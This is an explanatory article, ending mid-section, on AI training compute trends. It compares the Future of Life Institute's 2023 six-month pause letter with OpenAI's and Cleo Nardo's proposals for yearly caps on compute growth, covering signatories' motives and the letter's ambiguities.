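# Yearly caps on AI compute growth and the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause

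## What is training compute, and what were the two ideas for slowing its growth?

Two proposals for slowing the development of artificial intelligence began to circulate in early 2023, while the chatbot ChatGPT was still new. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, the newest model from the American company OpenAI, for at least six months. It was an open letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies. The other proposal was a cap on growth, under which laboratories could keep training larger models, but the computing power used to train the largest one could rise only by a set proportion each year. OpenAI had raised a version of this idea a month before the letter, and FLI quoted it there with approval.

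Comparing the two takes a way of measuring how large a training run is and how fast such runs have grown.

### Measuring a training run

Developers train a modern AI model by passing a large body of data through a network of adjustable numbers and repeatedly changing those numbers to improve the model's outputs. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations in that process. It is usually measured in *FLOP*, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers.

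A count of FLOP differs from a computer's speed, which engineers measure in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100, a chip common in AI data centres. It can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. The research institute Epoch AI, in its public database of AI models, puts GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would take 10,000 A100s about eleven weeks at full speed. Real training runs are slower than that, so GPT-4's needed more chips or more time. Epoch AI's figure is an outside estimate based on the likely hardware and duration, and the institute marks it as low-precision.

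Numbers of this size are easier to compare in *orders of magnitude* (OOM). One OOM is a tenfold increase, and the number of OOMs between two quantities is the base-10 logarithm of their ratio. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-3, which OpenAI released in May 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. GPT-4 took 70 times as much. The logarithm of 70 is about 1.85, so the training compute of OpenAI's largest model grew by about 1.85 OOM in a little under three years, or roughly 0.66 OOM a year.

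A growth rate of *r* OOM a year multiplies compute by 10ʳ every year. Small differences in *r* compound quickly:

| Growth rate | Yearly multiple | Doubling time | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 OOM a year | 1.58 (58% growth) | 18 months | 100-fold |
| 0.5 OOM a year | 3.2 | 7 months | 100,000-fold |
| 0.7 OOM a year | 5.0 | 5 months | 10,000,000-fold |

A *frontier model* is one at or near the highest capability developers have reached at the time. Capability is hard to measure on a single scale, so Epoch AI uses training compute as a proxy and counts a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by that measure when it was released. GPT-4 easily qualified in March 2023. By mid-2025, Epoch AI listed more than ten models with higher estimated training compute, so a new model trained with the same amount as GPT-4 would not have qualified.

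AI models improve through better methods as well as more training compute. *Algorithmic progress* means improvements in method that reach the same performance with less training compute. If one developer needs 10²⁵ FLOP to reach some level of performance this year, and another needs only 5 × 10²⁴ next year, algorithms have become twice as efficient. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures this by finding later models that match an earlier model's capability with less compute.

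*Effective compute* is training compute adjusted upward for algorithmic progress since some reference date, so a run of 10²⁵ FLOP with methods twice as efficient counts as 2 × 10²⁵ effective FLOP. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* uses Epoch AI's equivalent definition, which is how much larger a run would have to be to perform as well without the new methods. The two gains add on a logarithmic scale. If compute grows fivefold in a year (0.7 orders of magnitude, or OOM) and efficiency doubles (0.3 OOM), effective compute grows by 1 OOM.

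The two parts of that sum may not be fully independent. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the efficiency gain between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations whose benefit grows with scale. If that is right, a limit on compute would also slow algorithmic progress.

### Why compute became the quantity to limit

Developers need data, algorithms, compute and skilled people to make a model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), published a year after the letter, makes the fullest argument for governing compute in particular. Several of its authors worked at OpenAI. Anyone can copy a published dataset or algorithm at almost no cost, and nobody can reliably take it back. A chip is a physical object that only one company can use at a time, and its owner can refuse access.

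Chips are also easy to count, and their speeds are known, so a regulator who knows what hardware a developer has can work out how large a model it could train. Large clusters are hard to hide because they use so much power. A cluster of 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the successor to the A100, draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling.

The supply of AI chips also depends on a few companies. According to Sastry and colleagues, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip. New suppliers face high barriers, and existing ones cannot expand quickly. A government that wanted to monitor or restrict large training runs would therefore have only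 a few firms to deal with.

OpenAI's leaders had already made this argument more briefly in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a post on controlling systems far beyond human ability. They wrote that tracking compute and energy use gave some hope that an international inspection agency could work in practice.

Compute growth matters because compute has a large effect on what models can do. The evidence for this comes largely from *scaling laws*, patterns that researchers found by training many models of different sizes and recording how well each one predicted text. Prediction error falls along a power law as compute grows, so each tenfold increase in compute reduces the error by roughly the same proportion. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that increases in scale accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the previous decade.

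The relationship is looser for particular skills. Sastry and colleagues note that scaling laws predict a model's average error much better than its performance on any one task, which can jump unexpectedly. Heim and Koessler, who favour using compute in regulation, call compute an imperfect proxy for risk because some small models can be dangerous and some large ones harmless.

The link between training compute and capability has also weakened. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent gains to *post-training*, the further training that developers give a model after its main run, and to the extra computation a model uses to work through a problem at length before answering. In 2024, Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only the main run, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to its compute. That advice looks dated now that developers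 use more compute to train models to reason. A limit on the main run alone would cover less of what makes models capable in 2026 than it would have in 2023.

### How fast training compute has grown

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) was the standard measurement of training compute in early 2023. It estimated the compute used to train 123 milestone systems dating back to 1952. Before 2010, training compute grew by about 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, roughly in step with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. After 2010, when researchers took up deep learning, growth for most models rose to about 0.6 OOM a year. From late 2015, a few rich companies began training much larger models, starting with the Go-playing system AlphaGo. Training compute for these larger models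 grew by about 0.4 OOM a year, with a plausible range of 0.2 to 0.5 because there were only 16 of them.

People arguing about a growth cap in 2023 used a round figure of 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year for the growth in training compute. *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* (Nardo, 2023) took this figure from Epoch AI's chart of large models.

That figure is now out of date. The latest estimate, from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard (updated on 5 November 2026), is that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. This is 0.7 OOM a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months. The 90% confidence interval is fourfold to sixfold, which excludes the earlier figure of 0.5 OOM (about threefold). Part of the gap arises because Sevilla and colleagues included game-playing systems such as AlphaGo, which used exceptional amounts of compute for their time and so flatten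 the later trend. But the newer estimate also covers 2020 to 2023, so training compute for frontier language models was probably already growing faster than participants in the 2023 debate assumed.

All these rates are somewhat uncertain because developers often keep the inputs secret. When Epoch AI has no hardware or data figures for a model, it may infer training compute from benchmark scores. It tested this method on models with known compute, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size matters a good deal for a single model, but it has little effect on the overall trend, since Epoch AI finds a 10,000-fold increase since 2020.

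Training compute has grown because developers have used more chips at once, run them for longer and bought better ones. Most of the growth comes from higher spending. According to Epoch AI, the cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year, while a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. Together, these imply that compute grows a little over fivefold a year, close to the measured rate. Spending contributes about 0.54 OOMs a year and cheaper computation about 0.17.

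Growth in training compute might slow even without a policy. The length of frontier training runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year, and Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months make poor economic sense, because a developer who starts later can use better hardware and methods. If the trend continues, runs will reach that length around 2027. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so if runs stop getting longer, developers would have to add chips faster to maintain the same pace.

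### A pause, a growth cap and a ceiling

A *pause* halts the training of models above a stated level, for a set or open-ended time. A *growth cap* limits how much the largest permitted training run may grow each year, so compute can still rise, but more slowly. Both differ from a *ceiling*, which is a permanent, fixed maximum.

Suppose the largest training run stands at 10²⁵ FLOP and would otherwise grow by 0.5 OOM a year. Suppose also that developers return to their old rate of growth after a pause, without hurrying to make up lost ground:

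| Policy | Largest run after one year | Largest run after four years |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Six-month pause | 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Growth cap of 0.2 OOM a year | 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Ceiling at 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The pause and the growth cap have almost the same effect after one year, but after four years the largest training run under the pause is about nine times as large as under the cap.

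A ceiling also differs from a *reporting threshold*, a compute level above which a developer may still train but must notify or satisfy a regulator. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ FLOP. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, counted about 30 public models above that threshold in April 2025 and forecast between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. A ceiling at that level would have prohibited all of them. Kumar and Manning also tried a threshold that covers any model within one OOM of the largest run so far, which captures a steady 14 to 16 models a year. A growth cap also moves, but its level depends on the date, not on how large the biggest run would otherwise have been.

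The 2023 proposals were less precise than these definitions. The FLI's proposed pause covered systems "more powerful than GPT-4" but didn't give a threshold in FLOP. OpenAI wrote about limiting the growth of compute in February, but in May it wrote about limiting the growth of capability, which has no agreed unit.

### The sequence of events in 2023

Both ideas, and the first number for a growth cap, appeared within three months.

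- **24 February:** OpenAI published a post on preparing for artificial general intelligence, its term for AI systems generally smarter than humans. It included a sentence on limiting the growth of compute "at some point".
- **14 March:** OpenAI released GPT-4, which Guzman (2023), in *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*, reported the same day.
- **22 March:** This is the publication date on the FLI's letter.
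- **29 March:** The letter became widely known. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, a notice from the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, gives this as the day Bengio signed. Two days later Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, listed the Financial Times, Wired and The New York Times among the outlets that had covered it.
- **30 March:** Nardo proposed the first numerical growth target, 0.2 OOM a year, and credited the figure to Jaime Sevilla, the lead author of the 2022 study of compute trends.
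- **22 May:** OpenAI published its second post, in which its leaders suggested an agreement to limit the yearly growth of AI capability at the frontier.

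## What did the March 2023 letter ask for, and why did people sign it?

In *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) called for a halt that would begin immediately, be "public and verifiable" and include "all key actors". If the labs could not arrange one quickly, FLI said, governments should impose a moratorium. FLI used the rest of the letter to argue for the halt and to list what developers and governments should do in the meantime.

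### Who had to stop, and at what level

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) addressed its request for a pause to all AI labs, but only a few could train a model of GPT-4's size. FLI acknowledged this on 31 March in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), writing that the request concerned "a very small pool of actors". Everyone else could carry on, including researchers working on smaller models. Companies could also keep selling and using systems already on the market, so OpenAI would not have had to withdraw GPT-4.

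The letter did not define how to measure whether a system was "more powerful than GPT-4." FLI answered this objection in its FAQ by calling total training compute a good proxy for a model's power. It suggested that a pause could apply to training runs above some compute threshold, but gave no number.

The Future of Life Institute came a little closer on 12 April in *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a paper of recommendations for governments. A chart in the paper put GPT-4's training compute at about 700% more than that of the next-largest model, Google's Minerva. The GPT-4 figure was Epoch AI's estimate, so a regulator setting a threshold at that level would have needed OpenAI's cooperation or had to rely on a rough outside number.

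If the estimate was right, such a threshold would have affected developers unevenly. OpenAI could not have trained a model with more compute than the one it already had, while Google could have used eight times Minerva's compute (700% more) without exceeding the threshold.

FLI's FAQ did address whether a pause would let others catch up, though the question was about other countries. FLI replied that nobody "wins" by building uncontrollable systems and that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. It gave no calculation, but the chart allows a rough one. At fivefold growth a year, the recent trend, a developer at Minerva's level would need about 15 months to reach GPT-4's. That supports FLI's answer for a developer following the trend, but not for one that already had the chips for a much larger jump. The answer also assumes that the pause ends after six months.

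The first version of FLI's letter to circulate told labs to stop training systems "including the currently-being-trained GPT-5", as quoted in *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT*, a Wired report of 29 March 2023. OpenAI told the magazine that it was not training GPT-5. The final letter left the phrase out and named no particular training run to stop.

### Verification and the role of governments

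FLI did not explain in the letter how anyone would verify a pause, as *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT* pointed out at the time. In its policy paper, FLI proposed that governments monitor the use of compute in data centres, that firmware built into AI chips alert regulators to unauthorised large training runs, and that chip suppliers and cloud companies be required to check who their customers were. But the United States then required licences only for exporting chips to certain destinations, so it knew little about training runs at home, and checking an immediate pause would have depended largely on what the labs themselves reported.

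FLI did not say which governments should impose the fallback moratorium, under what law, or how long they should wait for the labs to pause voluntarily. Wired's reporters thought governments were unlikely to impose one within six months. If legislation took longer than that, a voluntary pause of the minimum six months could have ended before the moratorium meant to replace it was ready.

FLI asked the companies first because it believed that the labs would like a pause but felt competitive pressure to keep training. It argued in the FAQ that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. The phrase "all key actors" matters because a lab that stopped alone would lose ground, whereas a joint halt would leave each lab in roughly its existing position.

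### What was supposed to happen during the pause

FLI asked the labs to use the six months to work with independent experts on developing and adopting shared safety protocols for designing advanced AI. Outside experts would audit the protocols and oversee their use. FLI also asked researchers to concentrate meanwhile on making existing systems more accurate, easier to interpret and more reliable.

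Developers were also to work with policymakers on new institutions and laws. The letter has only a short list of these, which FLI expanded into seven recommendations in *Policymaking in the Pause*:

- **Audits:** Independent auditors should test powerful general-purpose models for risks, and developers should need a certificate before deploying them.
- **Compute:** Governments should make access to large amounts of computing power conditional on a comprehensive risk assessment.
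- **Agencies:** Each country should have an AI agency that can investigate systems and enforce rules.
- **Liability:** Developers of general-purpose AI should be strictly liable for the harm it causes, meaning that a victim would not have to prove negligence.
- **Leaks:** Developers should have to put a hidden mark in their models so that they can trace stolen copies. Someone had leaked Meta's LLaMA model a month earlier.
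- **Research:** Governments should spend much more on technical safety research, including at least 25% of the resources of any new national AI laboratory.
- **Content:** New standards should help people tell real media from synthetic media, and the law should require disclosure when a person is talking to a chatbot.

Only the recommendation on compute directly concerns the size of training runs, and it works like a licence. A developer that passed the assessment could train a model of any size, however much larger than the last one.

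FLI conceded in both the FAQ and the policy paper that six months would not be enough for all this, but it argued that a pause would still "hold the moving target still" while policymakers laid the foundations. This is a real reason to halt development rather than just slow it. During a pause, officials writing rules for GPT-4 would know that nothing more powerful was in training, whereas under a growth cap the systems they had to regulate would keep changing, only more slowly.

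### The step from OpenAI's growth limit to a halt

FLI did not make that argument in the letter itself. The letter cites OpenAI, which had written in February that it might at some point be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the leading developers to agree to limit how fast the compute behind new models grows. FLI replied, "We agree. That point is now." The next paragraph begins with "Therefore" and asks for the pause.

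The quotation supports part of FLI's case. OpenAI, the best-known AI developer, had said publicly that leading labs might one day have to restrain themselves together, and that compute was a sensible thing to limit. It could hardly object to collective limits in principle. It could still argue that the time for them had not come, which FLI disputed.

But someone could agree that the time had come to limit growth without agreeing to stop, since OpenAI's wording would let each generation of models be larger than the last. It also concerned an agreement among "the most advanced efforts" and didn't mention governments stepping in if the companies failed to agree. Its "may be important" was considerably weaker than FLI's "now".

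A defender of the letter could reply that a halt is a growth limit set at zero, which is true while the halt lasts. Over six months, the largest training run would grow by 78% at an unrestricted rate of 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, by 26% under a cap of 0.2 OOM a year, and not at all under the pause. FLI would still need a reason for choosing the strictest possible limit, and OpenAI's sentence does not contain one.

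FLI gives a better reason a few lines earlier, where it writes that labs should develop powerful AI systems only once "we are confident that their effects will be positive" and their risks manageable. If nobody could be confident of this for anything beyond GPT-4, then nobody should train such a system, however slowly compute was growing. This premise leads to a halt without relying on OpenAI, and to one longer than six months, since that confidence might take years or never come.

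The growth limit does not appear again after the quotation. It is not among the measures FLI listed at the end of the letter, nor is it in the FAQ or the seven recommendations. A lab that satisfied the new protocols could have made its next model ten or a hundred times larger.

### When would the pause have ended?

FLI's letter set a minimum pause of six months and a safety standard for the protocols, which should ensure that systems adhering to them are "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". But it did not require labs to remain paused until the protocols existed. A lab that resumed after six months without any protocols would have complied with the wording of the request, though not with its spirit.

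The Future of Life Institute's later descriptions of the pause differ on whether six months was the whole term. Its press release of 21 September, *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), treated it as the whole term. Three weeks later, a comment on *RSPs are pauses done right* (evhub, 2023) gave a much stricter reading. That post, by a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, defended *responsible scaling policies*, in which a developer commits in advance to stop scaling if its models become too dangerous for its existing protections.

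| Date in 2023 | Source | End of the pause |
|---|---|---|
| 22 March | FLI's letter | After at least six months |
| 31 March | FLI's FAQ | After six months |
| 12 April | FLI's policy paper | When labs have protocols ensuring safety beyond a reasonable doubt |
| 21 September | FLI's press release | After six months |
| 14 October | Comment under evhub's post | When someone has shown that the risk is gone |

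The commenter was very probably Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, whose name matches the username "aaguirre". In *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024), an article for the letter's first anniversary, he criticised companies that keep experimenting until their systems are manifestly dangerous and only then consider a pause. The commenter had made much the same complaint. The comment's "in my view" suggests a personal reading and not an official statement by FLI.

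The commenter presented the letter as asking that labs not resume until they had given an outside body an "affirmative demonstration that the risk is lifted". The commenter argued that a company that decides for itself when to resume faces the same competitive pressure that made it scale up in the first place. The letter's wording does not go that far, but the idea predates October, since FLI had written "until they have protocols in place" in April.

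The two readings describe very different policies. Under a six-month pause, developers would lose about half a year of growth. A pause that lasts until someone proves safety could last for decades and would in effect cap systems at GPT-4's level. The commenter accepted that reducing the risks of the next generation of systems might not even be possible. FLI's assurance that rivals would not have time to catch up applies only to the six-month pause.

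FLI's historical examples do not settle the matter either. In the FAQ, it cited scientists' halt to recombinant DNA experiments before the 1975 Asilomar conference, which drew up safety rules and let the work resume. The letter's examples of technologies on which society had "hit pause" include human cloning and eugenics, which nobody proposed to resume after six months.

It is also unclear how strict the safety test was. "Beyond a reasonable doubt" is the standard for a criminal conviction. FLI cited as precedent the principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), under which AI systems should not "pose unreasonable safety risk". That is a lower standard, which a car can meet despite its obvious risk of injury. The certification scheme in FLI's policy paper was more lenient still, because a developer could pass with some remaining risk if it disclosed that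 risk and had a plan to minimise the harm. Many models could be certified under that scheme without being safe beyond a reasonable doubt.

### Why people signed

Many signatories did not expect a pause. The best evidence for this is *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a paper that two students wrote for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They sent 143 emails, to the first hundred signatories with public addresses and to nearly every early signatory at MIT. They received 37 contributions, 21 through interviews and the rest through online forms. The interviewees included academics, active researchers and company executives on five continents.

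The sample is small and far from random. About a quarter of those contacted replied, and MIT is overrepresented. FLI had personally approached hundreds of researchers and industry figures before publication, so the early signatories may differ from the thousands who found the letter online. Most of the interviews took place in late April and early May, when no major lab had announced a pause, so some people may have remembered their original hopes as lower than they were.

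With those limits in mind, the answers are consistent. Almost none of the participants had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and several thought it was the wrong step. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that any signatory had expected one. Most participants did not share the letter's fears of catastrophe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" but signed anyway. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong.

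They all thought AI was being developed too fast, and they signed to say so publicly and to influence developers, regulators or ordinary people. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted to reach regulators, because he thought a thousand signatures would change nothing by themselves.

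A few did want the pause for its own sake. Reiner called it a wise decision, and the software developer Simon Mendelsohn thought slowing down would give humanity more time to prepare. James Koppel, a former MIT researcher who feared that AI could destroy humanity, went further than the letter. He did not think anyone could safely develop systems more powerful than GPT-4, and argued that even a 1% chance of extinction was reason enough not to try.

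Press interviews from the week the letter was published show a similar range of views, unaffected by hindsight. *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT* reports that Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin disagreed with parts of the letter and did not personally worry about existential dangers. He objected that OpenAI had upgraded ChatGPT to GPT-4 before anyone had time to learn how people would use and misuse the earlier version. Emad Mostaque, who ran the AI developer Stability AI, did worry about an existential threat and wanted companies to assess it before rushing ahead. Marc Rotenberg, the director of a policy centre, was preparing a complaint asking the US Federal Trade Commission to investigate OpenAI.

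### The best-known signatories

According to the letter's FAQ, FLI's staff wrote it after consulting several experts, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Bengio wanted labs to stop, but he said at the press conference for the letter that six months would not be enough to find all the solutions. Mila, his institute, also quoted him as saying that "we have to start somewhere" and that more ambitious proposals would have to follow.

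Bengio explained his reasons more fully in a blog post, *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*. He signed to alert the public to the need "to reduce the acceleration" of AI development, and wrote that he probably would not have signed a year earlier, before ChatGPT intensified competition between companies. He had little hope of persuading the technology giants. He worried mainly that people would misuse powerful models, for example to manipulate voters, and he distanced himself from much of the writing on long-term risks to humanity.

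Russell focused more on control. FLI's *Policymaking in the Pause* quotes him as saying that no country had an interest in releasing AI systems that people could not control. He compared careless development to the Chernobyl accident, which killed people and devastated the nuclear industry. Six months after the letter, he wrote in FLI's press release that governments had finally begun to take notice. He did not say there that the lack of a pause had made the letter a failure.

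Max Tegmark, FLI's president, told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, that he had never expected an immediate pause. He said his key goal had been to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down, because many feared being called Luddites. The interview took place in September, after six months without a pause, so he had some reason to define success in other terms. But his account agrees with what the early signatories told Struckman and Kupiec.

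Elon Musk was the most famous signatory, and his reasons are the hardest to interpret. Wired's reporters did not quote him on the letter and noted only that he had given OpenAI early funding and had recently been warning on Twitter about large technology companies driving advances in AI. Those warnings are about who controls the technology and do not show whether he wanted or expected a six-month pause.

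### Did any signatory propose a growth limit?

Several signatories suggested something close to a growth cap, but none of those quoted here named a yearly rate. Bengio came closest. He wanted to reduce the acceleration of AI, and he wrote in his blog post that society must accept "a certain slowdown in technological progress" for the sake of safety. A growth cap would produce such a slowdown, but so would a pause or a slow licensing process, and Bengio did not choose among them.

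Others proposed limits on size. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, told Struckman and Kupiec that it might still be possible to forbid training any model "bigger than 'X'" in certain domains. Albergotti mentioned to Tegmark that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and FLI, wanted to limit the computing power developers could use. Tegmark called this "one aspect" of regulation and compared large clusters of chips to plutonium and enriched uranium. He then discussed legal liability and checks on chip buyers. A limit of this kind stays fixed unless someone raises it on a schedule, and neither man is recorded in the interview as suggesting a schedule.

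This silence is weak evidence about what signatories would have accepted. Struckman and Kupiec's questionnaire covered whether a moratorium was necessary and whether it would happen, but not slower growth. People whose main objection was to speed might well have supported a cap. But many of them were complaining about how quickly companies released products to the public, and neither a limit on training compute nor the pause would have stopped OpenAI from putting an existing model into more products.

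### False signatures and conflicting totals

Some of the first signatures were fake. FLI had shared the letter under embargo, but someone posted it on social media before FLI was ready to publish, and people maliciously added others' names. In the FAQ, FLI said that it had since improved its checks and that all the signatories at the top of the list were genuine, which left open how many false names remained further down. At least one real signatory, Ken Holstein of Carnegie Mellon University, changed his mind and asked FLI to remove his name a day after signing.

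The list of signatories grew quickly. The philosophy site Daily Nous counted over 1,100 names on the night of 28 March (*A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*, 2023). FLI reported more than 20,000 in its April policy paper and 27,565 in a copy of the letter produced on 5 May. The counter on FLI's website stood at 31,810 in August 2026.

Struckman and Kupiec wrote that the letter had gathered over 50,000 signatures in less than two months. They did not explain the number, which is nearly twice FLI's count for early May. It may include signatures that FLI had received but not checked or displayed. FLI used "more than 30,000" in both September 2023 and March 2024, so that is the safer figure.

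The number of signatures is a poor measure of support for a pause, because many of the early signatories disagreed with the request. The names are more informative. FLI's selection of prominent signatories includes three research scientists at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, one of whom had co-founded FLI. It does not include the head of OpenAI, Google or Microsoft, the companies at the centre of the race the letter described.

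### FLI's later positions

By September 2023 FLI had shifted its emphasis from a voluntary halt to permanent regulation. In its press release for the letter's six-month anniversary, it called for developers to register large accumulations of computing power and to prove that powerful systems were safe, secure and ethical before getting a licence to deploy them. Aguirre said governments needed the ability to "steer and halt development" when it became dangerous. The psychologist Gary Marcus, another signatory, said bluntly that the letter had led to much talk but no new laws and no way to guarantee that language models would behave ethically.

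Aguirre wrote in March 2024 that the AI companies had, if anything, sped up. He called the letter's measures more urgent than ever, but did not set a new date for a pause or propose a rate at which companies could grow. He asked legislators to impose safety from outside and developers to build narrower, more controllable systems.

FLI's next major call for a halt targeted superintelligence instead, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Davies (2025), in *Leading AI, business, and media figures call for a slowdown*, reported its launch on 22 October 2025. The statement, which FLI reproduces in Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, seeks to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support.

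The new statement fills the main gap in the 2023 letter by specifying what must happen before the prohibition ends, and it sets no expiry date. Proof of safety would not be enough without public consent. In another way, the statement asks for less than the letter did, because developers could still train models far more powerful than GPT-4, as they already had by 2025, provided the models fell short of superintelligence. This limit on capability has the same problem as the letter's "more powerful than GPT-4", since nobody can say in advance exactly which training run would cross it.

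Russell signed again, and described the statement as a demand for adequate safety measures, not a ban or "a moratorium in the usual sense". By August 2026 it had 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as the pause letter. A month later, world leaders at the United Nations called for "pacing", or deliberately moderating the speed of AI development. The Future of Life Institute welcomed such calls on 24 September but said the urgency of the situation required practical solutions.

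## How would a yearly cap on compute growth work?

OpenAI suggested limiting growth in AI compute in two posts in 2023, in a single sentence each time. Between those posts, Cleo Nardo published a more detailed version on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. It included a formula, a yearly table and rules for counting compute. Nardo's version is easier to examine because it specifies most of what OpenAI left open.

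### OpenAI's two sentences

In its February post, OpenAI said it already wanted three safeguards: independent audits before developers release new systems, public standards for when to stop a training run, and insight for major governments into runs above a certain scale. It said two other measures, which FLI's letter later quoted, might become important "at some point": independent review before training and an agreed limit on "the rate of growth of compute".

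OpenAI's reason, given later in the post, was that an AI able to speed up its own development could bring major changes very quickly, and it thought a slower transition would be easier to make safe. It said developers would probably need to slow down together "at critical junctures", and that society might need the extra time even if researchers had solved the technical problems. Until then, OpenAI planned to keep releasing more powerful systems so that people could get used to them gradually.

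The blogger Scott Alexander (2023), in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, compared this to an oil company promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. He took seriously the argument that a careful developer can slow down only by as much as its lead over careless rivals, so it should use that lead when extra time is most useful, just before dangerous systems arrive. But he doubted that the plan would work, because rivals had matched OpenAI's language and image models within months, and because it relied on companies behaving much better later, when they would have more to gain from behaving badly.

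If Alexander is right, a limit that starts "at some point" needs a trigger that developers agree on in advance. The sentence on compute doesn't include one. OpenAI's charter had sketched one for a different promise, to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to building artificial general intelligence. A typical trigger would be the rival having a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Alexander thought even that was too vague, since OpenAI didn't say who would judge the odds.

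By May, OpenAI's leaders were suggesting a limit on a different quantity, "the rate of growth in AI capability at the frontier", which would be held to a certain rate per year. They gave this as one of two ways to coordinate the leading developers. The other was a joint project set up by major governments. An agreement to limit growth would be backed by a new organisation modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. They wanted the new organisation to inspect AI systems, require audits and test compliance with safety standards. They did not say whether it would also measure growth, or what it would do to a company that exceeded the limit.

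The switch from compute to capability matters because a developer could obey a limit on compute and still improve its models quickly through better methods. A capability limit would cover those gains, but it needs a scale to measure them. One candidate is the Epoch AI Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a regulator could at least define a limit of 7 points a year, half the recent pace.

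Neither OpenAI post gave a number for the limit, a starting date or an event that would trigger it. Only the May post mentioned an enforcer, an organisation that did not exist.

### The 0.2 OOM target

Nardo proposed that nobody, whether a nation, an organisation or an individual, should let training runs grow by more than 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year between 2020 and 2050. The largest permitted run in year *Y*, in FLOP, follows from one rule:

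log₁₀(limit) = 24 + 0.2 × (*Y* − 2022)

The 24 stands for 10²⁴ FLOP, which Nardo takes as the level of large models in 2022. Each year adds 0.2 to the logarithm, which multiplies the limit by 10^0.2, or about 1.58, so the limit grows by about 58% a year. It doubles about every 1.5 years (0.301 ÷ 0.2, where 0.301 is the base-10 logarithm of 2) and increases tenfold every five years.

| Year | Logarithm of the limit | Largest permitted run | Share of GPT-4's compute (2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP) |
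|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 24.2 | 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 8% |
| 2026 | 24.8 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 30% |
| 2029 | 25.4 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 120% |
| 2032 | 26.0 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 480% |

Developers have already used far more compute than this path allows. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for Elon Musk's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is roughly 80 times the limit for 2026, and the formula would not allow a run that size until the middle of 2035.

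Nardo took the rate from Jaime Sevilla. It is close to how fast training compute grew before deep learning, and Nardo found it a little faster than the hardware trends of the time. It is still a little faster than the improvement in chip performance per dollar, which Epoch AI estimates at 49% a year. At that pace, a developer whose largest run grew by 58% a year would need to raise its training budget by only about 6% a year, compared with the recent 3.5-fold annual growth. So a cap of 0.2 OOM would stop nearly all the growth in spending while letting developers use better chips.

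### What counts towards the limit

Developers could easily get around a limit on single training runs. They could train a model up to the limit, stop, and then begin a "new" run starting from the finished model. Nardo dealt with this by counting an *effective training footprint*, a running total attached to the model itself:

- **New models:** A model with random starting values has a footprint of zero, and training adds every FLOP used.
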